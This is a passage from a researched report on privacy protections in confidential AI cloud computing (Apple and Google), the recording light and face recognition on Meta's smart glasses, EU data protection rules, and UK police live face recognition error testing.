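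The five requirements stayed the same, but the hardware that enforces them changed. Apple had previously designed both the servers and their processors. The new servers combine Intel processors that provide enclaves, NVIDIA chips with similar protection and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, so they would reject any version Google substituted. But Google has physical possession of the servers.

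Apple added several measures to address this. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system, which should make it harder to add a tampered-with machine unnoticed. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a corrupt or hacked supplier cannot vouch for the machine by itself. The keys are kept in a separate enclave that receives no outside input. Apple also applies its rules on inspection and administrator access to the software outside the enclave, although an enclave is supposed to make that software harmless. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that the two companies built an open-source version of this software so that others can inspect it.

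Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early requests may not have had all of them. It also promised to publish all the software, provide research tools and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. The latest quarterly audit listed in July covered the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the expansion.

### One hundred days of review

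Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's system between spring and autumn 2025. They spent 21 days on the architecture, 20 on encrypted sessions and attestation, 44 on other selected components and 15 on the public report. These components included the front-end server, the relay, the transparency log, crash handling and the rules for outgoing connections.

The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD enclave platform, so the consultants assumed that AMD's hardware isolates data as intended. They checked whether Google correctly used the protocol that encrypts traffic between its internal servers, but did not examine the protocol's code.

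Some of the checks were shallow. The consultants gave more than 370 connections to other Google services what they called a "light-touch" review. They lacked permission to check for themselves that a crash would not save a copy of the memory, so Google crashed three programs while sharing its screen to demonstrate this. The consultants could not feasibly confirm that only these three programs handle raw user data. They recommended testing the system in operation and having outside auditors evaluate its logging rules.

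The review produced eleven findings, none of them rated high or critical.

| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Medium (3) | Unlimited message queues could exhaust a server's or phone's resources; oversized attestation data could do the same; timing could link a user to a request |
| Low (4) | Misleading documentation of a software function; incomplete record of how a session began; fragile checks of phones' certificates; malicious apps could use up a phone's certificate quota |
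| Informational (4) | Google and a relay company could unmask users together; misuse of manufacturers' certificates could lock out users; phone owners might extract their device's keys; crash tools displayed program output |

The report's summary rates the overall risk of overloading the system as low, but its table rates two of the three underlying weaknesses as medium. These weaknesses could interrupt the service but would not expose a photo. Google said it was fixing the two medium ones.

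The timing problem could let Google link a photo to the phone that sent it. Before sending a request, a phone contacts a token-signing server that can identify the device. If only one phone did so in the seconds before a photo arrived, Google could infer whose photo it was, whereas if 1,000 did, timing alone would leave 1,000 candidates. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large files would be easier to pick out over time. Google called the risk theoretical and said the number of simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. Anderson and colleagues agreed that timing would be hard to exploit, but still considered it the most prominent privacy risk because a single insider might try and would be unlikely to be caught.

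Google also disputed the concern about program output. It said that its systems automatically remove user data from debugging messages, that automated tests check this removal for errors, and that anyone who disabled it would leave a trace in code reviews. It acknowledged that bugs were still possible.

NCC Group concludes overall that Google has "robustly limited the risk" of exposing user data to outsiders or unexpected processing, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Users get strong protection against a rogue administrator because no single employee controls Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. If Google acted as a whole, it could make Borg Prime issue false permits to a modified front-end server that copies every photo. The relay would be the only remaining protection, and it would only make a particular person's photos harder to find.

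The launch promise of "not even Google" is therefore accurate for individual employees but too strong for the company. Anderson and colleagues regard this power as unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips that process the data. They knew of no commercially reasonable precaution that Google had neglected. The same argument applies to Apple, which designs its own chips. However, the false permits would exploit a software arrangement. A phone that checked servers against a public log could expose such a change, even if it could not stop Google from building a rigged chip.

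### Why the server has to see the photo

In principle, a server could answer the tourist's question without decrypting the photo. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the user can read. The road toll described earlier used a simpler, related technique to add up hidden prices, but a large model performs an enormous number of operations on a single photo. Anderson and colleagues judged the best existing methods too slow for AI by many orders of magnitude.

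Another option is multi-party computation, which splits the data among several companies. Suppose one number in a photo is 7 and the model has to triple it. The phone could send 12 to one company and −5 to another. Each triples its number, and the phone adds the results, 36 and −15, to get 21. Neither company learns the 7. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange extra messages for each multiplication. The method also fails if enough of the companies collude.

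These techniques can already handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature. Modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation, according to the review. If producing a signature this way took a hundredth of a second and the time grew in proportion, a task a million times larger would take nearly three hours, and one a billion times larger almost four months. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect that, for the foreseeable future, practical AI will work on unencrypted data, with users trusting the maker of the hardware.

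### When an enclave fails

Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on commercial enclaves, so an enclave makes reading the data harder but not impossible. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which is a particular concern when the suspected attacker is the operator, who controls the building and can work on a machine undisturbed. An attacker who extracts a signing key may also be able to forge attestations, and a phone would then accept an unprotected machine as genuine.

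Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access may sometimes extract data from a node, so it tries to make large-scale attacks expensive and small ones nearly useless for spying on a chosen person. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by an independent security firm, notes that non-targetability also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data. The requirement for two manufacturers in Google's data centres and Apple's decision not to rely on enclaves alone there follow the same reasoning.

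Private AI Compute uses relays too, and AMD's technology includes defences against some kinds of leakage. But NCC Group's 100-person-day review did not cover the AMD platform, so it provides no evidence about how well those defences work.

### What outsiders can verify now

Outsiders can examine Apple's own nodes more closely than Google's system. Apple provides a virtual version of a node that runs on a Mac, and publishes some of the source code for the most security-critical parts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used this virtual node to find a flaw that undermined the system's privacy guarantees, for which Apple paid $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting server software before release 5E290.3. The discovery is good evidence that outside inspection works, but it also shows the limit of attestation, which could correctly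 confirm that a node was running one of the flawed versions.

| | Apple's own nodes | Apple's system at Google | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fingerprints | In a public log | Apple applies the same requirement | In a public ledger since 2025 |
| The software itself | Public within 90 days | Publication promised in June 2026 | In 2025, outside auditors needed access to Google's internal systems |
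| Check before sending data | Phone compares attestation with the log | Phone accepts only software that Apple has approved | Internal services in 2025; check by the user's device announced in September 2026 |
| Outside testing | Virtual nodes and rewards | Tools and live research nodes promised | Audits; rewards promised in 2025 |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) called the first audit a foundational step and promised that future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the phone and the server, and confirm that it contained only software that Google had approved and third parties could examine. Google needed this change because NCC Group had found that only the company and auditors it admitted could verify whether the system had been compromised.

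By September 2026 Google had delivered part of this. In *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Google had published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and had invited privacy experts to review the design. But Pogorelec writes that devices "will be able to" verify the software before sending personal data, which suggests that this protection was not yet available. Pogorelec also mentions no way for outsiders to inspect the attestation evidence from both ends, so the central promise of 2025 cannot yet count as fulfilled.

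At the same time, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan to let the system retain context, which it had until then erased after each task. Google plans to store what an assistant needs to remember in an encrypted database for each user, with the keys only on the user's devices. When the assistant needs the information, an enclave will decrypt it temporarily, process the request, save anything new and encrypt the database again. As a possible use, Pogorelec describes someone viewing assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opening them on a laptop.

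This would weaken the protection that deletion provides. An attacker who compromises a stateless server today cannot get last month's photos, but one who compromises a server with access to a user's memory might get months of context while the enclave has it open. Keeping the keys on the user's devices protects against someone who steals the stored database, but not against misuse of the data inside the enclave during a request. The passers-by in the tourist's photo have no keys. A stateless server deletes their picture after answering the question, but an assistant with a memory could keep a description of them for as long as the tourist wants.

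## Smart glasses and the people they record

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses look like ordinary eyewear, but PPC Land (2026) lists a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and a wireless connection inside the frame. The wearer, unlike bystanders, accepts Meta's terms and can change settings in an app. Meta's main safeguard for bystanders is a white light on the front of the frame, which blinks when the camera takes a photo or video. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* advertises it as "a light you can't miss". A sensor is supposed to disable the camera if anything blocks the light.

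The recording light on smart glasses gives people a chance to object or walk away, but it does not reduce what the camera collects. It therefore protects only those who see it, know what it means and still have time to react.

### A light under software control

The safest arrangement puts the light on the same power supply as the camera, so that the camera cannot get power unless the light does too. No software, whether a hacker's or the manufacturer's, can then run the camera with the light off. But a photo takes a fraction of a second, and nobody would notice so short a flash. A small circuit can solve this by keeping the light on for a few seconds longer.

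In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University got the webcams in Apple computers sold until about 2008 to film with the indicator light off, by replacing the software on the camera's own chip. The design allowed this because the light depended on the signal that put the image sensor on standby, not on the sensor's power supply.

Software also controls when the light on Meta's glasses comes on. The Hamburg data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany, found that on the newer of two models the light stays off when the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, even though the assistant needs the camera to answer. If the light shared the camera's power supply, it would come on every time the camera did, so software must control it. Meta (2026) states that the light has no off switch. That is true for the wearer, but Meta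 could update the software to turn the light on in more cases or fewer.

If the sensor that detects a blocked recording light measured only the surrounding light, it would be hard for it to distinguish a strip of tape from a dark cinema. A strict setting would disable the camera at night for wearers who hadn't covered the light, while a lenient one would miss some coverings. The Hamburg investigators found coverings that hid the light without triggering the sensor.

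### Repairs from 2021 to 2026

When Meta released its first camera glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, in 2021, regulators in Italy and Ireland asked how they complied with privacy law, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*. The Irish regulator questioned whether the tiny recording light could alert people that they were being recorded, and Meta later enlarged the light.

Meta says it introduced the check for a blocked light with its "second generation of glasses". The Hamburg authority tested the check on the model released in 2023, so Meta presumably means that model, although shops call it Gen 1. Some owners responded by altering or destroying the light itself. On 7 July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera when the glasses detect such damage. PPC Land points out that Meta has not disclosed how the detection works.

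The glasses still checked for a covered light only at the start of a recording, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). In late August, Meta began rolling out another update that continues the check until the recording ends. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, acknowledged that more fixes would probably be needed.

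*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Meta had switched off the cameras on thousands of users' glasses by 1 September. The company estimated that people had tampered with less than 0.1% of the glasses it had sold. If that estimate rests on what the glasses detect, it leaves out any tampering that escaped detection. Owners who tamper are also more likely than others to want to film people secretly, so the percentage may understate the harm.

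Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services. It says several of these businesses have closed, according to Android Central's *Meta just closed another loophole*. In California, a bill introduced in February 2026 would make it a crime to disable the light on a wearable recorder used in a place of business, or to sell the means of doing so. Repeat offenders could pay up to $10,000.

### Which pictures the light announces

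Meta's assurance that the light blinks applies only to content the wearer captures "for your gallery", meaning the wearer's collection of photos and videos. Questions to Meta AI use the same camera, but the pictures do not go into the gallery.

| What the wearer does | Light on the 2023 model (Gen 1) | Light on Gen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo for the gallery | Bright flash of about a second | Brief blink |
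| Films for the gallery | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asks Meta AI about something in view | Dim glow | Off |

In another mode, called live AI, the assistant follows what the wearer sees and hears over a longer period. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for shop staff, says that the light stays on throughout the session.

A photo for the gallery stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it to a phone, while a picture for the assistant goes to Meta. On the Gen 2 model, the light therefore warns bystanders only about the picture that stays with the wearer. The distinction makes some sense from Meta's point of view, because a wearer can embarrass people by posting a gallery video online, but cannot do so with a picture that the assistant analyses and the gallery never stores. However, the light does not help a bystander who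 objects to Meta having the picture at all.

Meta says it automatically blurs faces and number plates in pictures for the assistant. The Hamburg investigators found software that masks faces before the system stores some images. Blurring reduces the risk, but a name badge, distinctive clothing or a question that names someone can still identify a person.

The light also does not indicate when the glasses are picking up sound. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) warns that some glasses have microphones good enough to pick up background conversations that the wearer is not part of. The Hamburg tests were more reassuring about accidental recordings. The wake phrase "Hey Meta" worked almost exclusively for the wearer, apparently because the five microphones can detect where a voice comes from. False activations were rare and involved similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis".

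Future glasses may use the light even less. Two days after the July update, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing a prototype that photographs its surroundings every few seconds (cited in Reeves, 2026). According to people familiar with the project, Meta had no plan to turn on the light for these pictures.

### Two authorities look at the same light

The recording light on a pair of smart glasses can work perfectly and still fail to warn anyone. An engineer can test the electronics with a light meter, but testing whether the light warns people requires participants who are not already looking for it.

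German authorities have reached opposite conclusions about how visible the recording light is. Staff of the Federal Network Agency, which can ban disguised recording devices, inspected several models at various distances and in different lighting. They concluded that a bystander could clearly tell that the glasses were recording from up to five metres away (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). The agency refused to show its documentation and has no plans to publish it.

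The Hamburg authority found the glasses' recording light hard to recognise in many settings, especially outdoors in sunshine. Only people close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses could regularly see it. The Hamburg report does not state the distances and angles used in the tests, according to Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests.

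Both authorities may be right about what they saw. The light reaching the eye from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance, so at five metres it is one twenty-fifth of what it is at one metre. That may be enough in a dim corridor. In the sun, reflections from the frame make the lamp harder to see, and someone standing to the side may get only a small part of its beam. Publishing the lamp's visibility at fixed distances, angles and light levels could settle the disagreement, but even good results would only establish that a person *can* see the light.

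### Seeing a light and taking it as a warning

The clearest figures on whether people notice a camera's indicator light come from laptops. In an experiment published in 2015 by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, people worked in front of a computer whose webcam light came on. Of those doing tasks on the computer, 45% noticed the light, compared with 5% of those working on paper. When the researchers added a symbol on the screen, the figures rose to 93% and 59%.

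These percentages do not carry over directly to glasses. A laptop's light faces its user at arm's length, whereas the light on glasses is on someone else's moving head. Glasses also have no screen that could show a bystander a symbol. But the gap between 45% and 5% illustrates that whether people notice a light depends heavily on where their attention is, and a person in a café has little reason to look closely at a stranger's glasses.

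Research on wearable cameras has mostly studied people's opinions and experiences. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) describes work by Koelle and colleagues, whose participants found status lights too subtle. They strongly preferred a physical shutter, since anyone can see that a covered lens takes no pictures. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) covers a study of people who wear camera glasses, which gathered accounts of how bystanders reacted but did not measure how many of them noticed a recording.

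*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of wearers and bystanders, raises the possibility that people who have never learned what the recording light means will not recognise it as a warning. Meta advises wearers to show others how the light works, which may help among friends but is unlikely to help with strangers on a bus.

The share of bystanders who receive the warning is roughly

*w* × *n* × *u*

where *w* is the share of recordings in which the light comes on and remains uncovered, *n* is the share of bystanders who notice it, and *u* is the share of those who understand it. Suppose tampering affects one recording in 1,000, half of bystanders notice the light and half of those know what it means. Then 0.999 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives just under 25%. Ending all tampering would raise the figure by about 0.025 percentage points, while a light that 80% of people noticed would raise it to 40%. For ordinary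 recordings, Meta's updates of July and August improved the factor that was probably already the best of the three.

It would not be difficult to test directly whether bystanders notice the recording light. Researchers could seat volunteers in a waiting room, supposedly for some other study, opposite an actor in smart glasses. The light would blink as it does during filming in half of the sessions and stay off in the rest. Afterwards the researchers would ask whether the volunteers had noticed anything about the actor, then whether anybody had filmed them, and finally explain the deception. The sessions without a light are necessary because some people will claim to have seen one anyway. With about 100 volunteers facing a blinking light, the researchers could estimate the noticing rate to within 10 percentage points. They would have to repeat the experiment outdoors, and also with single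 photos, since a bystander has only about a second to see that flash.

Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, reports a representative survey of people aged 16 and over, in which 82% considered a clearly visible sign of recording important. The survey also found that 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, and 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses. These two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents had used the glasses or would like to but did not want others to record them that way. In France, the data protection authority CNIL surveyed 2,128 people online in January 2026, according to its *Smart glasses*. UODO's *Smart Glasses*, a leaflet from the Polish authority, reports that 67% of them saw the glasses as a threat to privacy.

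### What contractors saw

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that human reviewers were viewing footage from Meta's glasses. According to GDPR Local's *Smart Glasses and GDPR*, contractors in Kenya who reviewed the footage to help train Meta's AI models had seen people in the bathroom, people having sex, and banking details. Members of the European Parliament put formal questions to the European Commission.

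In March customers sued Meta in a federal court in California. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that Meta marketed its glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view and label them. On 31 August the plaintiffs expanded the case to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but appeared in recordings. The settlement over Apple's Siri, by contrast, left out guests who did not own a device. The court has not yet decided whether bystanders have a valid claim.

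According to the guide for Sunglass Hut staff, Meta's position is that photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user shares them. When users share content with Meta AI, the company sometimes has contractors review it to improve the service, after filtering the data to protect privacy. This is consistent with the newspaper's account that reviewers saw footage. The dispute is over whether customers understood that asking the assistant a question could count as sharing, and whether the filters worked. The bathroom scenes suggest that at least some filters failed, though blurring faces would not have removed those scenes even if it had always worked.

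The Hamburg authority's examination shows how little of this an outsider can check. Its investigators took the glasses apart but could not read the memory chip. They recorded the app's network traffic, but most of it was encrypted. They also asked Meta for the data it held on their test account. None of these methods revealed who opens a picture after it reaches Meta's servers, which the public learned from the workers in the Swedish case.

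The investigators found shortcomings in the controls Meta gives wearers. Deleting the chat history did not remove the same questions from a separate voice log under a different menu. Withdrawing consent to the storage of voice recordings stopped new ones from being stored but did not delete the old ones. A bystander whose voice is in one of those recordings has no access to either menu.

### The household exemption

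The GDPR does not apply to individuals who process personal data for purely personal or household purposes. Without this exemption, a parent who filmed a birthday party would need a legal basis for recording each child. In its statement of 13 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out how the exemption applies to smart glasses.

| Use of the glasses | The wearer's position under the GDPR |
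|---|---|
| Sharing a video only with a relative or friend | Exempt |
| Translating something for oneself in a private context | Exempt |
| Posting a video on a public social media account | Responsible as a controller |
| Recording for professional, official or political purposes | Responsible as a controller |

The board says the exemption must be read narrowly. It cites a 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, because his security camera also covered the public street. Even an exempt wearer may break other laws, including criminal law.

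The exemption applies only to the individual. If an AI service analyses a picture from the glasses to answer the wearer's question, its provider is still responsible under the GDPR for that processing. The board adds that such providers should not rely on users to meet the providers' own duties, such as informing the people in the picture. The Sunglass Hut guide makes users responsible for getting consent before they take a photo or video, but this would not be enough for a picture that Meta itself processes.

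The GDPR is harder to apply to photos and videos in the wearer's gallery. A wearer who films strangers on a train and shows the video only to a friend may be exempt. Meta becomes a controller only where it helps to determine the purposes and means of the processing, which is harder to argue if the video never leaves the wearer's devices. Nobody may then have a duty under the GDPR to inform the passengers, and the recording light may be their only notice. Similarly, Article 25 imposes no direct duty on the maker of a shop camera who never handles the footage.

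The Hamburg authority interprets the law more strictly. It compares a commuter who can have an AI assistant analyse strangers to the operator of a body-worn camera. If the wearer has not opted out of AI training, the exemption no longer applies in the authority's view, because the data also serve Meta's purposes. The wearer and Meta are then jointly responsible, and both need a legal basis. The authority believes they will rarely have one for bystanders' data under current law, though the EU is considering changes to the rules on AI training.

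Consent is an impractical basis, though the obvious one. If each of 40 passengers in a carriage were 90% likely to agree, and decided independently, the chance that all would agree would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority that people must learn, at the moment of collection, who is filming and why. The Hamburg authority concludes that a faint light cannot convey this and suggests signs or spoken announcements.

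### Warnings that people cannot ignore

In the press release accompanying the October statement, EDPB chair Anu Talus called for warnings that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". Talus's examples were bright lights, audio signals or voice cues, privacy-respecting notifications on nearby smartphones, and distinctive designs.

Each of these options has a drawback. A sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but deaf bystanders would miss it. Meta considers it impractical to play a sound loud enough to carry, and plays a shutter noise that only the wearer hears. A smartphone notification could explain what the glasses are doing, but bystanders would have to carry a phone, keep the feature on and perhaps reveal their presence to the glasses. A distinctive frame warns people before any recording starts and needs no electronics, but it conflicts with a selling point of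 the product, its resemblance to ordinary glasses. The CNIL (2026), in an overview of the G7 regulators' approaches, observes that manufacturers deliberately make the two indistinguishable.

The easiest improvement would be to switch on the light whenever the camera is in use, including when the AI uses it to answer a question. Meta could probably do this on existing glasses through software. A light that shared the camera's power supply would be better still but would require new hardware. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, makes a related criticism in *Smart glasses*, that the light does not always show which features are active.

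On the same day the board published "The connected gaze", an interview study that it had commissioned from a digital sociologist at the French authority's suggestion. The study examines users' experiences of smart glasses and how non-users perceive the risks. It found that people sometimes use the glasses to watch one another and to gather evidence for disputes. People's ability to use the devices also varies widely, which creates an imbalance of power between wearers and the people they record. Interviews cannot establish how common such uses are, but they show that a wearer who wants evidence against a neighbour or a former partner has a reason to hope that the light goes unnoticed. A design that assumes people are taking holiday photos overlooks this motive.

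### Blind wearers and bans

The camera can help blind people in ways a phone camera often can't, because it leaves their hands free and points where they turn their head. A wearer can ask the assistant to read a letter or describe a crossing. The glasses also work with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers over live video. According to the Sunglass Hut guide, the app has more than 900,000 blind and low-vision users and nine million volunteers. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs of glasses to visually impaired adults in Ireland.

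The Hamburg authority recognises a possible exception for wearers who are blind or have low vision. Their legitimate interests in navigating, identifying objects and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's interests, though the authority would decide each case individually. It notes that a white cane or guide dog often makes these wearers recognisable. However, seeing a cane or dog does not let bystanders know that the glasses contain a camera, and many people with low vision use neither.

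Blind wearers would lose the assistant's help entirely under a ban, but a light that turns on during AI questions would hardly affect them, since the assistant would still answer. Bitkom wants regulators to treat accessibility as a binding criterion, and argues for information and better product design instead of prohibition. Its members have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the point about accessibility still holds.

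Germany already has a law that could support a ban. It prohibits devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret recording. The Federal Network Agency applied it to a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, in 2017 (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). The agency sees no grounds to ban Meta's glasses because it considers their recording light recognisable. Whether the glasses are legal therefore depends heavily on an inspection that nobody outside the agency can review.

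In August the human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and against several retailers. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) demands a sales ban on the Gen 2 Wayfarer and binding "Safety by Design" rules to stop people being filmed without their knowledge. Reporters had documented two cases in which wearers allegedly filmed women secretly, one by the Alster in Hamburg and one at the Munich Oktoberfest. In November the federation of German consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban and opened proceedings against Meta, according to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026). The Ray-Ban suit concerns notices in online sales, so it may not settle whether the recording light is adequate.

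*Do Smart Glasses Need Tougher Privacy Safeguards?* (Carey, 2026) includes an interview with Jakub Zientala, a public affairs consultant who considers a general ban impractical and wants regulators to work with manufacturers on stronger built-in protections. Working with manufacturers is more promising than a ban if regulators also set a measurable standard, such as the share of unprepared people who must notice the warning at three metres in daylight. Without a standard, "better design" could mean only another small increase in the size of the warning light, and a ban would be easier to defend.

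Some places have banned smart glasses without waiting for regulators. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports bans by schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues. The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly allowed no exceptions to its ban in 2026, even for prescription lenses. Local bans make sense in a changing room, where a recording light would not make filming acceptable. But staff can enforce a ban only if they recognise the glasses, and a ban without exceptions also turns away blind visitors who wear them.

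### Names for strangers

The indicator light on smart glasses shows bystanders at most that a camera is on, not whether software is also being used to try to identify them.

In April 2026 more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta abandon NameTag, a face-recognition feature for its glasses, warning that stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers silently. According to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026), *WIRED* reported in early June that Meta had already put face-recognition code for the glasses on millions of phones. PPC Land reported that users could trigger the code manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, announced the code's removal on 8 June, but PPC Land dates Meta's change to late June.

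The Hamburg investigators found no active face recognition, but found empty database tables in the app with names such as "face_group". PPC Land suggests that they tested a different software version from the one *WIRED* examined, so both results may be correct. Such findings can quickly go out of date, because an app update could add or remove the feature without any visible change to the glasses.

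There is a reasonable case for a limited form of face recognition in smart glasses. A blind wearer might like to know that a colleague has entered the room, as a sighted person would. The wearer could enrol colleagues who agree, and the matching could run on the glasses. But to find a colleague, the software has to analyse every face in view, including those of people who have not agreed to this. The glasses could delete unmatched faces immediately, as a driver-monitoring camera can delete its images, but bystanders would have to trust that they did. The software would also make mistakes, and police forces have measured how often their own systems do.

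EU rules forbid driver monitoring systems from identifying anyone, but no equivalent rule covers smart glasses. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with exceptions that include explicit consent, and the Hamburg authority concludes that both Meta and the wearer would have to comply if the identification feature were active. A wearer could get consent from a colleague at the office, but not from a stranger on the train who can't tell the glasses from an ordinary pair.

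## Police face recognition in Britain and its error tests

British police use live face recognition to find wanted people in a crowd. Cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photos of people the police are looking for. At least 13 forces had used it by March 2026, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Like face recognition in smart glasses, the software can mistake one stranger for another, but here a police officer may approach the wrong person as a result.

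Police and ministers promise that false matches are rare and do not fall unfairly on particular groups. Testers can make this fairness measurable by requiring the false positive rate to be about the same for every ethnic group, or so low that the difference has no practical effect.

### From a passing face to an officer's decision

The camera sits on a van or a lamppost. Software finds the faces in the video and skips those that are too small or turned too far away. It converts the features of each remaining face into a set of numbers called a template, then scores how closely that template resembles the one for each watchlist photo. If the best score reaches the threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person.

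The face recognition software used by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match and blurs their images, according to the official summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). McMillan reports in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (2026) that Cambridgeshire Police delete images linked to an alert within 24 hours.

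The other safeguards are police procedures. The Met's policy allows live face recognition at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior authorisation and an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate. The police also choose the threshold that the software enforces.

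Officers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photo of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

### Four hundred people in the crowd

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, ran the most detailed British test (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). It recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76 from agencies for acting extras and from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the participants walked through the crowd at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the recorded video through the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police used.

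To measure the true positive rate, the testers added the participants' photos to the watchlist and counted how often the software recognised them. To measure the false positive rate, they removed those photos, so any match with a participant was a mistake. The remaining watchlist held 178,000 police custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Each measurement covered about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

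The watchlist was about 20 times as large as any that police had used, so that the software would make enough mistakes to analyse. Each extra photo adds another chance of a false match, so while the rate of false matches is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist. Dividing the rate by 17.8 therefore gives an estimate for a watchlist of 10,000 photos.

| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False positives, 178,000 photos | Estimate for 10,000 photos | Asian, Black and White participants falsely matched |
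|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8, 22, 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0, 0, 0 |

With adjusted face-detection settings, the software recognised 89% of watchlist members at the default threshold of 0.60. Its estimated false positive rate at that threshold was 1 in 6,000 for a 10,000-photo watchlist.

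At a match threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black participants at least once, compared with 3 of the 170 White participants, a statistically significant difference. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no significant imbalance, judged the system equitable and recommended that police use a threshold in that range where possible.

However, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the error rates were equal. With the adjusted settings, the software falsely matched seven people at a threshold of 0.60, of whom four were Asian, three Black and none White. White participants made 45% of the walks. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of no White person among the seven would have been 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. This figure overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but the pattern matches the one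 at lower thresholds. A higher threshold removes most of the errors, leaving too few to show which groups they affect most.

True positive rates varied too. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and the other groups on 90%, a difference that was just short of statistically significant. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77% of participants under 170 centimetres tall and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter participants.

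The test was easier than police work in some respects. The watchlist photos of participants were at most a day or two old, the weather was bright, and the testers asked participants not to look down at their phones. No officer reviewed the matches, so the study measured the software alone.

It also provides little evidence on whether the software confuses relatives. The participants included identical twins, whom the software never confused, but both twins were on the watchlist. In searches with still photos, each twin scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against the other's picture, which is typical of a correct match. If only one twin had been on the list, the other would probably have triggered a false alert at every threshold in the table.

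### A day's alerts at four thresholds

An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This depends on the error rates and on how many watchlist members walk past. If *C* people pass the camera, *w* of them are on the watchlist, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

true alerts = *w* × *t*

false alerts = (*C* − *w*) × *f*

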